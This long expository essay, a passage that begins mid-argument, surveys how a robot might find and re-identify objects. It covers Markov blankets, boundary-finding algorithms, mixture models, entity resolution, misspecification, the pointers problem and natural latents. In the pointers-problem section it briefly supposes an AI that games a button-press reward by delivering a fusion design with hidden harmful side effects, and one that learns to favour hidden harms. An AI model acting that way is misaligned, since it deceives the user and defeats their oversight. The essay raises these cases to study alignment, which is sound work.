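Rain and the potted plant don't appear in this calculation. Each would multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels, so the answer is 0.86 regardless of either.

The blanket includes heat, even though heat has no effect on the shortage, because the soil and the flower's drooping alone don't separate the shortage from the terrace. Suppose the robot has no thermometer, hot and cool days are equally common, and the potted plant droops on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool ones. Then the probability of a shortage is 0.87 if the potted plant is drooping and 0.96 if it is upright, because a drooping potted plant suggests a hot day, and heat would explain the flower's drooping without a shortage.

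Ordinary algorithms for finding a Markov blanket start with a target variable that someone has chosen. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) describes one called Grow-Shrink, which uses conditional independence tests to expand a candidate blanket around the target and then prune it. Finding an object is harder because the algorithm must also work out which variables belong inside the boundary.

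### From a blanket to a thing

In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses the blanket to define a thing. He proposes that something exists only if it has internal states that a blanket separates from the external states around it. He divides the blanket into sensory states, which the internal states don't influence directly, and active states, which the external states don't influence directly. In a bacterium, the sensory states might be those of the cell surface and the active states those of the filaments beneath it. Things nest inside one another, so a city contains brains and a brain contains cells, each with its own blanket. As part of his free energy principle, Friston argues that the internal states of such a thing behave as if they were inferring the causes of what happens at its surface.

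*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) found that Friston's work defined a Markov blanket in two different ways. Some of the work required that internal and external states not directly influence each other, while other work required them to be conditionally independent at any one moment, given the blanket's state at that moment. The paper proved by counterexample that neither condition implies the other.

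An object and its environment can share information even when we know the state of the boundary and they never affect each other directly. In a three-bit example, the boundary bit b takes a new random value at every step, and the object bit z and the environment bit s both copy the value that b had one step earlier. z and s are therefore always equal, but the current value of b gives no information about either, so they share a full bit even when we know b. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind blankets to networks without loops or time, where this problem doesn't occur.

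Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They agreed that the blanket condition requires certain terms in the equations of motion to vanish, and acknowledged at least one technical error in the 2019 monograph. Later versions of the theory condition on the blanket's whole history instead of its present state. This works for the three bits, because the history of b determines both z and s. Biehl and colleagues also found the step from having a blanket to making inferences unjustified. Conditioning on the history doesn't justify that step, but an algorithm that only looks for objects doesn't need it.

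Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, adapted the blanket to describe the boundaries of living systems, from cells to countries, partly so that AI systems might learn to respect them. Real boundaries leak, so he measures the leaks. He divides the world into the viscera V (the inside), an active boundary A, a passive boundary P and the environment E. The leak inwards at each step, which he calls infiltration, is the mutual information

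I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where the primes mark the next step. Suppose the inside is one bit, the environment is a fresh random bit at every step, there is nothing in between, and the inside has a 10% chance of copying the environment's bit. Infiltration is then about 0.05 bits per step, compared with 1 bit if it copied every time. A matching quantity measures the leak outwards. Critch also requires the system to make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going, which a bacterium does and a stone doesn't.

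Friston's and Critch's definitions can be used to test a proposed boundary, but a search needs more than that because far too many boundaries pass. In a row of cells where each cell's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbours' values, a cell at one moment has a blanket of ten others: three at the previous moment, three at the next, and four at the same moment. Every cell in the row has such a blanket, including cells in empty air.

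### The agent that turned left

In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, Abram Demski presented an argument by Sam Eisenstat that the approach cannot work for anything that reacts to its surroundings. For example, a snail might crawl towards a light that comes on to its left or right. The model has one variable for each patch of ground at each moment. A boundary that includes only the left-hand patch misses the snail half the time, and one that includes both patches always contains some bare ground. Watching which way the snail goes doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the model before anyone knows the values of its variables. Someone could build a model with a variable for the snail itself, wherever it is, but they would have to find the snail first.

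Wentworth replied that a blanket can consist of quantities calculated from the model's original variables, and need not be a fixed set of those variables. The temperature of a person's skin, for example, is a valid quantity even though the skin moves, and we can know that it belongs to the blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski withdrew the argument, noting that it had needlessly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model.

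The reply creates a problem for Critch, who wants to say which influences go in and which come out, because a quantity calculated in a complicated way from many patches of ground may have no clear causes or effects. Another participant in the discussion suggested allowing a quantity only if changing it corresponds to definite changes in the underlying variables. Wentworth thought the simplest version of the idea still lacked a piece related to where the agent is.

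### Labels that can change

Beck and Ramstead fill that gap with their changing labels: S for the environment, B for the boundary and Z for the object. The data are readings from many small elements, such as particles or points along a fuse, and each element has one label. The model also has three groups of latent variables, s, b and z, which summarise what the environment, boundary and object are each doing as a whole. An element's reading depends only on the group that matches its label.

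The blanket is built into the way the groups change. In the notation of Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, and leaving out constants, the model is

s′ = A_ss s + A_sb b + noise

b′ = A_bs s + A_bb b + A_bz z + noise

z′ = A_zb b + A_zz z + noise

where the algorithm learns the matrices A. There is no z in the first line and no s in the last, so the object and the environment can affect each other only through the boundary. The labels follow a similar rule. An element can't go straight from environment to object, but has to spend at least one step as boundary.

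Many labellings satisfy these rules, and even with labels that never change, finding the best blanket is NP-hard. Beck and Ramstead therefore add Occam's razor and look for the labelling that gives the simplest account of the whole system. Their score is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data, and latent variables that don't earn their keep reduce it. The algorithm improves the score in rounds:

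1. Given the current estimates of the latent variables and the matrices, it calculates the probability of each label for every element at every moment.
2. Given those probabilities, it re-estimates s, b and z over the whole recording.
3. It updates the matrices, the noise levels and the chances of moving from one label to another, and starts again.

Beck and Ramstead ran 50 rounds from each starting point, repeated this at least ten times for each system and kept the run with the highest score.

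To illustrate the first step with made-up numbers, suppose a point on a fuse was boundary a moment ago. A boundary point stays boundary with probability 0.7, becomes flame with probability 0.2 and becomes environment with probability 0.1. The model expects temperatures of 1 for flame, 0.5 for boundary and 0 for environment, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the point now reads 0.9. That reading fits flame best, but points usually keep their labels, so the probability is 49% for flame and 51% for boundary. If the next reading is also 0.9, and flame points stay flame with probability 0.8 and otherwise become boundary, the probability that the point was already flame at the first reading rises to 67%. If the point had instead been environment a moment earlier, its probability of being flame now would be zero, however hot it was.

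### Cradle, fuse, butterfly and cell

Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulated systems.

| System | Labels the algorithm typically found |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle: five hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide | Object: the balls that are swinging. Environment: the balls at rest. Boundary: balls at the moment of collision |
| A burning fuse, with fuel, oxidiser and temperature readings at 200 points | Object: the flame. Boundary: its front and back edges. Environment: burnt and unburnt fuse |
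| The Lorenz attractor: one point moving chaotically around two butterfly-shaped wings | Object: the point when it is on the left wing. Environment: the same point on the right wing. Boundary: the crossing between them |
| Particle Lenia: particles that arrange themselves into something like a cell | Five objects: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus |

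The fuse is the most impressive case, because critics had given flames as examples of things that can't have a blanket. A flame keeps none of its matter, since each bit of fuel is part of it only briefly before turning to ash. With fixed labels, only stretches of fuse could count as objects, and any stretch would be as good as another. When labels can change, the object label moves with the flame, and in one simulation it disappeared at about the time the flame went out. Some runs gave worse answers, such as labeling the burnt stretch behind the flame as the object, but they scored lower.

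The model's latent variable for the object tracked how much heat the flame was releasing, while its latent variable for the environment held the best record of the flame's position. So the algorithm represented the flame's position as part of the environment rather than as a property of the flame.

The fuse test doesn't show whether the algorithm follows a particular flame or finds whatever is burning, because there was only one flame. If someone lit the fuse at both ends, a model with one object would probably give both flames the same label. It might also give the old label to a new flame lit after the first had gone out.

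The other results suggest that the labels often follow a kind of behaviour rather than an individual object. In the cradle, the algorithm labels the left-hand ball as the object until it lands, and a moment later it labels the right-hand ball instead. This is reasonable for following a pulse of momentum, but it would be a mistake if somebody had pointed at the left-hand ball. In the Lorenz system, the same moving point is sometimes labelled as the object and sometimes as the environment. When the simulated cell's membrane grew rotating arms, the algorithm gave it a new object label. A robot that relied on the label to refer to its owner's flower would lose track of the flower when the bud opened.

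None of this is a failure by Beck and Ramstead's own standards. They wanted to classify objects as well as find them, and they define two objects as the same type when their boundaries behave the same way statistically. Two flowers of the same variety could easily meet that definition, so the robot would still need the owner's outline.

### Is the blanket in the cradle or in the model?

The cradle had a second common solution, in which the resting balls are the boundary, a ball swinging on the right is the object, and a ball swinging on the left is the environment. Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the cradle in both ways, as one pendulum or as two groups of interacting balls. (An older method with fixed labels always picked out an object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging.) The balls are the same under both descriptions, so it is hard to say that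 one boundary is really there and the other isn't.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues had warned against this slide from a model to the world in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after Judea Pearl, who introduced the idea as a property of graphs, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries. A Pearl blanket is part of a model, so it can change when the modeller chooses different variables, even if the world stays the same. Friston blankets could settle where an organism or a mind ends, but only with extra assumptions about reality, and the answer would then depend on those assumptions rather than on the mathematics.

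Beck and Ramstead largely concede this. They write that a blanket shows only that a system can be divided in a certain way, and they don't claim that their labels have any deeper metaphysical standing. Good labels help with prediction and compression. This standard seems right for an algorithm, and it is enough for a robot that only needs to find its flower again. But it also means that the algorithm can't show that an observer with other interests has drawn the wrong boundary.

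Possati adds the interests to the score. His version of the algorithm, which he built for product design, gives a boundary a lower score if it would not do what the designer requires, for instance if a cup's surface has the wrong properties. If several boundaries fit the data equally well, the algorithm picks the one that best meets the requirements, and if the data are completely uninformative, it relies on the requirements alone. He demonstrated the method in a small simulation and left open whose requirements should count. For the garden robot, they would have to come from the owner.

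### Poking the world instead of watching it

All these methods depend on a record of what happened. If nothing strikes a cell wall in that record, measures such as infiltration cannot show whether the wall would hold. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, instead tests what would happen if something changed. He replaces the contents of one region of a simulated grid, leaves the rest alone and runs the simulation again. A later region counts as a continuation of the first if its contents reveal what the change was, and as separate if they reveal almost nothing.

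This can distinguish exact duplicates. Comparing their contents can't show that there are two of them, but a change to one need not affect the other. It can also track an object whose contents are completely replaced, as long as each step changes only a few bits and the object keeps passing on changes made to it. For the ship of Theseus, a scratch on the original hull can affect both later ships, one through the repaired hull and the other through the old planks. Once the planks are removed, a scratch affects only one of the ships. Doubrovinski concludes that one ship has become two and that there is no further fact about which is the original. Wentworth's smallest-summary criterion could instead favour the ship made from the old planks.

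His main theorem concerns a grid in which a cell is on at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbours are on now. A square pattern q cells wide splits into four separate individuals by step q. At every power-of-two step from q onward, each individual is an exact copy of the original pattern.

Doubrovinski also defines an interventional version of the blanket, which he calls autonomy. A region is autonomous if changes inside it reach some later region in full while changes in the ring of cells around it hardly reach that region. For a square four cells wide with a ring two cells thick, the ring leaked nothing into one of the copies at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but as much as 16 bits at some other steps. The figures are the same for any square of that size, whether it contains a pattern or empty space, so the blanket idea doesn't pick out any objects in this grid. He thinks it would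 need a rule that produces self-repairing membranes, and nobody has yet built one for which the result is provable.

Doubrovinski's method requires changing any set of cells and replaying history, which is possible in a simulation but not with a camera in a garden. He also measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern, a length that no algorithm can calculate in general.

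Biehl and Virgo (2026), in *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems*, treat patterns like molecules. An observer first lists the shapes that count, such as the two shapes a glider takes in the Game of Life, and then the reactions they can undergo, such as moving, vanishing and appearing. The description of each step should use as few reactions as possible, and only one description should achieve that minimum. One glider moving is a single reaction, but one glider vanishing while another appears is two, so the rule selects the description in which the glider continues. People show the same preference when they see one flower before and after a leaf blows past, but here the rule is explicit. Biehl and Virgo argue that gliders satisfy it under a suitable definition. But the observer has to supply the shapes, which a boundary-finding algorithm is supposed to discover. The method can also miscount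 symmetrical shapes. A stationary two-by-two block looks the same from eight frames of reference, so one natural version of the method counts it as eight blocks.

### What the algorithm needs to be given

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm doesn't need to be given an object's outline, but it does need a lot of other information. Beck and Ramstead chose in advance how many latent variables each label could have, and they allowed up to 11 objects in the simulated cell. In the cradle and the cell, each series of readings also came from the same ball or particle throughout, so the algorithm had to group the particles but didn't have to work out which particle was which.

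The algorithm also handles gaps in the data poorly. Beck and Ramstead simplified the model by letting labels change at rates that don't depend on what the object is doing, so the predicted labels soon become guesses when no readings arrive. They say this version can't be relied on for prediction. If the robot's camera were turned off overnight, the algorithm could do little better than guess in the morning which readings belonged to the flower. The model also assumes that the latent variables change linearly and treats everything else as noise.

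Pixels stay in place like the points on the fuse, but they don't affect their neighbours the way heat passes from one point on a fuse to the next. Two adjacent pixels may show a petal and a wall 40 centimetres behind it. A passing cloud or a bump to the camera changes every pixel at once, so the pixels inside a flower's outline are not independent of those outside it, even if we know every pixel along the edge. Before the robot could use an algorithm like this one, something else, perhaps a network that segments images, would have to turn its pixels into readings from particular places in the garden.

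## Would Bayesian pattern learning find the same objects?

People may find objects by noticing recurring patterns in their experience, without looking for boundaries. A reader of *Pointing to a Flower* thought the brain picks out a flower roughly this way, as an instance of a pattern it has learned by clustering, or sorting data into groups of similar items. Wentworth's method instead looks for the boundary with the smallest summary, and the reader doubted that it could reliably give the same answers. The reader thought that either the method would often disagree with people, or Wentworth had let human patterns into it without noticing.

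Wentworth replied that his method follows naturally from roughly Bayesian clustering. Someone looking at a flower infers, without seeing its cells, that something inside it stays the same, because this explains why the flower looks so similar from day to day. The boundary method looks for that hidden structure directly in the low-level model, so its answer depends less on what a particular observer sees. He described it as a search for the structures that such clustering could, in principle, identify.

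The reader asked whether recurring patterns and stable inner structure always occur together. "Emotion", "grammar", "running" and "cold" name recurring patterns, but not physical objects with stable inner structure. The reader couldn't think of a stable structure that forms no recurring pattern, and Wentworth agreed on both points. So clustering finds more than the boundary method does. For example, a dog and a child can both be running, but nobody can draw a boundary around one instance of running and ask a robot to find that same instance days later.

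Wentworth had used objects unlike anything seen before as an argument against clustering. The reader replied that known patterns combine, so someone who knows rubber and wine glasses would recognise a rubber wine glass at once. This covers new combinations but not an object whose parts are all unfamiliar. A better answer is that a strange object forms a pattern by itself, because it looks much the same from one moment to the next. A hundred frames of it make a cluster even if nothing else resembles it.

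That answer determines whether the robot clusters different flowers together to learn a kind, or different sightings of one flower to recognise an individual.

### How many kinds?

The usual tool for kinds is a mixture model, a generative model for data that come from several groups. For each data point it picks group j with probability pⱼ and then draws the point from that group's distribution ψⱼ. With k groups, the overall distribution is

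f(x) = p₁ψ₁(x) + p₂ψ₂(x) + … + pₖψₖ(x)

The bag of two coins was a small mixture model, with the coin's identity as the group label. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label once the groups are known. Working out how many groups there are is harder, because a model with more groups can always fit the data at least as well.

Bayesian model comparison handles this with the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model assigns to the data after averaging over all the values its parameters θ might have:

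P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | θ) P(θ | model) dθ

For example, the robot checks ten petals on each of two plants and records whether each petal is streaked or plain. Petals on plants of the same variety all have the same chance of being streaked, and the robot initially treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The marginal likelihood of a particular record with h streaked petals out of n is 1/((n + 1) × C(n, h)), where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h petals from n.

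If one plant has nine streaked petals and the other has one, the probability of the data under the two-variety model is 1/110 for each plant, or 1/12,100 for both. The one-variety model uses a single chance of streaking for all twenty petals, ten of which are streaked, and the probability falls to about 1 in 3.9 million. The data are therefore about 320 times more probable under the two-variety model.

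If both plants have nine streaked petals, the two-variety model still gives 1/12,100, but the one-variety model now gives 1/3,990, so the data favour one variety by about 3 to 1. The two-variety model could fit just as well with both chances set to 0.9, but it gives the data a lower probability, even without a separate penalty for complexity, because it spreads its probability over many combinations that didn't happen.

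Only some data have a true number of clusters. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) points out that clusters of images or documents are often only a convenience, so it makes no sense to ask for their true number. Recordings of several neurons do have a true number of clusters, one for each neuron. The garden contains both cases, since the bed has a definite number of flowers, but the number of varieties may depend on how finely a gardener wants to divide them.

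### Why individuals are not just small kinds

The psychologist John Anderson suggested that one kind of mixture model, the Dirichlet process mixture, could sort objects into categories and also sort sightings into objects. The model always assigns some probability to a new cluster. There are at least two reasons to doubt that it is suited to identifying individual objects.

One is the size of the clusters. Zanella, Betancourt and colleagues (2016), in *Flexible Models for Microclustering with Application to Entity Resolution*, note that in every mixture model, clusters grow in proportion to the data. If 100 of the first 300 flowers are red, the model predicts about 1,000 red ones among 3,000. But in a survey of households, each person may appear only once or twice, however many people take part. Their models let clusters stay small, and did better than standard mixtures on almost all versions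 of two of the four collections of records. On the other two, which were noisy and had few fields to compare, every model did badly.

This objection applies to a robot that keeps moving to new flower beds, but not to one with a fixed camera, since ten times as much film of one bed contains ten times as many sightings of each flower.

The other reason is that deciding whether two sightings are of one object takes knowledge about the world. *Object discovery and identification* (Kemp, Jern and Xu, 2009) describes two photographs, one of Alice and one of Bob, each sitting next to a statue and eating a sandwich. The statues look identical and so do the sandwiches, but most people would conclude that there was one statue and two sandwiches.

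Kemp and colleagues studied a simpler case with an urn of balls on a computer screen. Each ball had a serial number visible only under ultraviolet light, and each drawn ball went back into the urn before the next draw. Their model assumes that the urn holds n balls, where n is at most 1,000 and has a prior proportional to 1/n, and that every draw is equally likely to produce any of them. If the same ball comes up on the first four draws, the urn probably holds few balls, because three repeats in a row have a probability of only 1/n³. If four different balls come up, it probably holds many.

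Leaving colour aside, their assumptions imply a 22% chance that the second draw will produce the same ball as the first, and a 78% chance that it will produce a new one. After four draws of the same ball, the chance of getting it again rises to 96%. After four different balls, the chance that the fifth will be new rises to 89%. Twelve participants rated these possibilities, and their ratings changed in the same direction.

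In Anderson's model, the chance of a new ball after m draws is θ/(m + θ), where θ is a fixed number. With θ = 1, the chance after four draws is 1/5, whether those draws produced one ball or four different ones. The more flexible Pitman–Yor mixture accounts for how many different balls have appeared, but no setting of it reproduced the participants' growing expectation of new ones. Kemp and colleagues' model did not predict that most participants would rate every possible number of balls as equally likely when they had seen little informative evidence.

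A last experiment tested whether the number of individuals people think they have seen affects what they infer about the kind. Forty participants saw identical-looking eggs drawn from an urn eight times, and were told the eggs belonged to a species called Kwiba. Other objects in the urn suggested that it held about four eggs in one condition and just one in the other. Four eggs of the same size are evidence that the species varies little in size, but one egg seen eight times is hardly evidence of that. As the model predicted, participants who thought there was one egg accepted a wider range of sizes as Kwiba eggs, though the difference was small and only marginally significant. So a learner who miscounts individuals can also misjudge how much the kind varies.

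### Nineteen features out of twenty

To decide whether Friday's flower is Monday's, the robot can compare them feature by feature. Let there be twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the third petal has a tear. Each matches with a probability of 0.95 if the two sightings are of the same flower and 0.5 if they are not. If nineteen match, the odds in favour of the same flower change by a factor of

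(0.95/0.5)¹⁹ × (0.05/0.5) = 1.9¹⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 20,000

Each match nearly doubles the odds of identity, and each mismatch divides them by ten. Fifteen matches out of twenty would therefore count against identity by more than six to one, even though two unrelated flowers would match on only ten features on average.

Statisticians use the same calculation to link records about people, as *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) explains. In 1959 Newcombe and colleagues used it to match 34,138 birth records from British Columbia with 114,471 marriage records. No single field was reliable, since people misspelled names and left out ages. But by combining the fields, they found about 98.3% of the true matches, and only about 0.7% of their links were wrong. Fellegi and Sunter later added a middle category for pairs that a person should check. A garden robot could likewise ask its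 owner about flowers it isn't sure it has matched correctly.

We still have to multiply the prior odds by the factor of 20,000. If Friday's flower is equally likely to be any of 1,000 flowers, the prior odds are 999 to 1 against its being Monday's flower. Multiplying gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour, a probability of 95%. With a million candidates the probability is only 2%, because about twenty other flowers would match on at least nineteen features by chance.

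The calculation also treats the features as independent, which Binette and Steorts say is often untrue of real records. If ten of the features depend only on the variety, a neighbour of the same variety matches on those ten as often as the flower itself does, so they provide no evidence about which of the two it is. If the mismatch is among the other ten, the factor falls from 20,000 to about 32. But some matches deserve more weight than the calculation gives them. Two records that share the name Xander are more likely to be about one person than two that share the name John. Similarly, a match on a tear that only one flower in a hundred has would multiply the odds by about 95 instead of 1.9.

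### Which sighting goes with which flower?

With several flowers in view, the robot can't judge each pair separately. Engineers who work on tracking call the wider task data association. Imagine flowers A and B on Monday and flowers 1 and 2 on Friday, with no others, and these factors in favour of each match:

| | Friday's flower 1 | Friday's flower 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's flower A | 30 | 20 |
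| Monday's flower B | 25 | 1 |

Flower 1 considered alone goes best with A, but that pairing leaves B with flower 2, and the product for the arrangement is 30 × 1 = 30. Pairing flower 1 with B and flower 2 with A gives 20 × 25 = 500, so this arrangement has a probability of 94% if both were equally likely to begin with.

*Object Identification in a Bayesian Context*, by Huang and Russell, shows how to calculate the probability that any two observations in a stream covering many objects are of the same object. Their method compares observations in pairs. Pasula, Russell and colleagues (1999), in *Tracking many objects with many sensors*, found that comparing pairs fails when each object is observed more than twice, so they also had to estimate each object's lasting properties.

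In the example with twenty features, the figures of 0.95 and 0.5 come from a simple model. Each feature has a true value that never changes and is equally likely to be yes or no, and the robot reads it correctly 97.4% of the time. Two readings of a feature on the same flower agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 95% of the time. Readings from different flowers agree half the time. If the true values changed at random between sightings, readings from the same flower would also agree only half the time, so no number of matches would be evidence that both sightings were of the same flower.

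Suppose the robot sees the flower on Monday and Tuesday, with the same reading for all twenty features, and Friday's flower matches on nineteen. Multiplying the factors from comparing Friday's flower with each earlier sighting gives odds of almost 400 million to 1. But the Monday and Tuesday readings agree because they come from the same true values, so this counts most of the evidence twice. If the robot instead uses the first two sightings to estimate the true values, and compares Friday's flower with the estimate, the factor is about 17,000. This is slightly less than the factor from Monday's sighting alone, because the robot is now more certain that the one feature that didn't match is a real mismatch.

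Once the model includes lasting properties, the sightings are conditionally independent given those properties and the assignment of sightings to objects. But the number of possible assignments still grows very quickly with the number of flowers, so Pasula and colleagues used a method that samples likely assignments at random. In a simulation of motorway traffic, the method accurately estimated where cars had joined and left the road, even when the links between neighbouring sensors were very unreliable.

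### Lookalikes

The robot can't use visible features to tell apart two snails whose shells look exactly alike. Every feature that matches one matches the other, so the factor is always 1, and the robot has to rely on where the snails have been.

Suppose the snails are on top of a wall, at the 0 cm and 10 cm marks, and each moves every minute by a random Gaussian step with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If a snail is at the 1 cm mark a minute later, the odds that it is the first one are e⁴⁰ to 1, or more than 10¹⁷ to 1. If the camera had instead been off for 100 minutes before that sighting, the standard deviation would have grown to 10 cm and the odds would be only about 1.5 to 1. Taking a picture every minute makes it nearly certain which snail is which from one picture to the next, as long as the snails stay apart. If they meet and crawl over each other, the robot may be left with even odds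 about which is which, and perfect film of everything afterwards will not improve those odds.

Belief in hidden structure explains why a snail's path matters. If each snail in the robot's model has its own anatomy, which lasts and moves with the shell, then "this is the first snail" means that the first snail's anatomy is inside this shell. The shell's path is evidence of whose anatomy is inside, even if nobody has ever seen the anatomy.

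The belief alone doesn't help the robot tell the snails apart, because even a thousand unseen features don't change the odds. But if someone had scanned both snails before they met, a new scan could show which was which, and nineteen matches on twenty hidden features would again shift the odds by about 20,000 to 1. For a robot with this model, even odds mean that it doesn't know which snail is which. A model that only sorts appearances would put both snails in one cluster, so it couldn't represent that uncertainty. People clearly do more than sort appearances. Kemp and colleagues note that a dinner guest can be sure of having met eight people even if two of them were identical twins the guest couldn't tell apart.

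So Wentworth's reply to his reader is convincing if "roughly Bayesian clustering" includes paths and lasting hidden properties, but not if it means grouping things by how they look. The reader never said which they meant. The word "pattern" suggests grouping by looks, but a brain that tracks objects through time must do something closer to the first.

### When the true process is not in the model

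All these calculations assume that the robot's model allows for what really happens. The twenty-feature model assumes that a flower's features don't change, but a flower that was a bud on Monday may have opened by Friday. If opening changes six of the features, the other fourteen still match, and the factor is 1.9¹⁴ × 0.1⁶, or about 125 to 1 against it being the same flower. Observing more features strengthens the wrong conclusion. With a hundred features and the same share of mismatches, the odds against are about 30 billion to 1.

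Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning no setting of the model's parameters matches the process that produced the data. Even slight misspecification can make a mixture model's count of clusters wrong. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that, under mild conditions, the probability of any particular number of clusters goes to zero as the data grow. If petal widths within a variety don't quite follow a bell curve, one bell curve will still fit fifty flowers well enough. With 10,000 flowers the misfit is obvious, and the model adds more bell curves to correct it.

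In their simulations, the count kept growing even when only 1% of the data came from a distribution of the wrong shape. They also tried a standard mixture model on gene activity in mouse brain cells. With 100 cells it found the accepted number of cell types, but with more cells it found more types. A robot using such a model would keep finding new varieties as long as it kept filming. Setting a maximum doesn't fix this, because the count then typically settles at the maximum.

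Methods that give less weight to badly fitting points can help. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) reports a test in which one such method found the three true clusters, while the standard version found five. But the robot may get no warning that it needs such a method. *CliPS* (2026) points out that the usual ways of choosing clusters always return an answer, even when the model is unsuitable for clustering.

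A misspecified model can also predict well while its latent variables are wrong. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* discusses models that infer how much shoppers value different drinks from what they buy. If people want cold drinks on warm days and the model has no variable for temperature, it may attribute the preference to something else that correlates with warm weather. Steinhardt writes that calling a variable "the utility function" doesn't make it one. Similarly, a variable called "the owner's flower" may not refer to the flower.

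Steinhardt and Evans worked through an example in which a program infers what Alice wants from what she does. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. One version of the program assumed that she plans rationally apart from random slips. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, so after she had put it off for six days, this version assigned a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she finally finished, it attributed the whole sequence to random slips, and its estimate went back to roughly where it had started. Another version allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

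They also explain why good predictions may not reveal the mistake. If a person spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a program that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A program that correctly models the goal but gets some details wrong may score lower. Similarly, in the garden, if the flower stays in its place in 99 frames out of 100, a tracker that follows the place is right 99% of the time, and it may beat one that follows the flower with a poor model of how stems lean.

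In language modelling, models that treated text as a simple sequence predicted the next word better than models based on the tree structure of grammar, though researchers had expected the opposite. Steinhardt and Evans cite this result as a reason to doubt that the correct idea will eventually be the one that is learned, while granting that one might expect it to be, because it also predicts the details better.

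Steinhardt suggests judging a latent variable by whether it supports good predictions in many different situations, including ones created on purpose. If the owner moves the flower's pot across the terrace, the tracker that follows the place fails at once. One commenter didn't see how this gets around misspecification, and Steinhardt says it is unclear how to train for situations that never occur in the data. Another argued that a capable enough learner would drop a bad model and look for a better one, as a person would after seeing a straight line fitted to a curve. That is a good answer when the misfit shows up in the readings, but it doesn't help with the snails, because a tracker that has swapped them predicts every later picture as well as one that hasn't.

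## When will two agents with different models mean the same thing?

A robot that never confuses two snails can still misunderstand its owner, because "my flower" is a variable in the owner's model of the garden. To carry out the request, the robot needs something in its own model that matches. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks the general question: given a latent variable in one agent's model, which variables, if any, correspond to it in the world or in another agent's model?

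People mostly care about the true values of latent variables, such as whether their spouse is happy, rather than their own estimates of them. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person would hate a world with a hidden massacre, but will rank it highly if the pictures don't show the massacre. If a few pictures show mass graves on the news and the person ranks those worlds low, the AI may learn that the person prefers massacres that stay out of the news. People also want some things they can never check. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system wants the name to be there, but may never find out whether it is.

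Wentworth also considers a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Convincing this person that the ghosts are happy wouldn't satisfy the wish, and since there are no ghosts, it's unclear what would. An AI that wants to help will make wrong predictions if it plans with the person's model, but its own model may not contain the variable that the person cares about.

Peter de Blanc had described an earlier form of the problem, which he called an ontological crisis, where a single agent adopts a new model while its goal still refers to the old one. The robot would have such a crisis if its first model divided the bed into squares, some marked "flower", and an update replaced the squares with stems growing from roots. The goal "keep square 14 in flower" has no obvious translation if two stems lean over square 14.

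### Whose beliefs should guide the translation?

Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth borrowed the name of the problem, agreed with the description but didn't want researchers to impose a solution from outside. He thinks an AI should also respect people's preferences about how it translates their goals. If an AI had exactly the right goals but believed that the moon was made of blue cheese, its owner could reasonably reject its plans. Demski concludes that an AI should use a person's prior as well as their goals. He argues that this loses nothing when the AI knows better, because if the person's prior gives good reason to trust the AI's model, an AI that starts from that prior will come to trust the model too.

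Human beliefs contain many mistakes, so Demski means the prior that people would endorse on reflection. This suggests a way for an AI to handle ghosts. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and the AI could learn how they think one should respond to such discoveries.

Wentworth accepted much of this, but still thought there was probably a general method for matching variables. The method would return an error for ghosts, and he agreed that there was no obviously correct way to handle such errors. The two positions seem compatible, because even a robot that reasons from its owner's prior has to work out which part of the owner's model is about the flower without being able to look inside the owner's head.

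One commenter thought that advanced AI would make the matching easy. An AI that understands English well will know what "my flower" means, so the hard part is getting it to care, which the commenter called the motivation problem. For example, an alien might learn all about human happiness from a long conversation and still not care about it. Wentworth replied that even if the AI contains a matching variable, designers need to know which variable it is, or have some other way of pointing to it, before they can build a training signal around it. Suppose an AI learns to maximise how often a user presses a button, and the user promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may know exactly what the user wants and still deliver a design whose side effects the user won't notice until after pressing.

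Understanding English may not be enough to find the matching variable. Another commenter distinguished an AI whose variables refer to the same things as a person's from one that only predicts how the person will use words. A robot of the second kind could predict every time its owner will say "that's my flower", including when the owner is looking at a photograph.

### Two conditions for a shared concept

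Wentworth and Lorell responded to Quine with a condition, natural latents, that is meant to guarantee a match between different models. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* introduces them with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She copies only the green lines onto a second sheet for Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. Anyone with either picture can see the green lines, and once they know those lines, they can learn nothing more about Bob's picture from Alice's.

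To state this exactly, let X₁ and X₂ be two observations and Λ a latent variable. Λ is a mediator if the observations are conditionally independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ is redundant if either observation is enough to determine it:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

where H(Λ | X₁) is the entropy that Λ still has, on average, once X₁ is known. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant.

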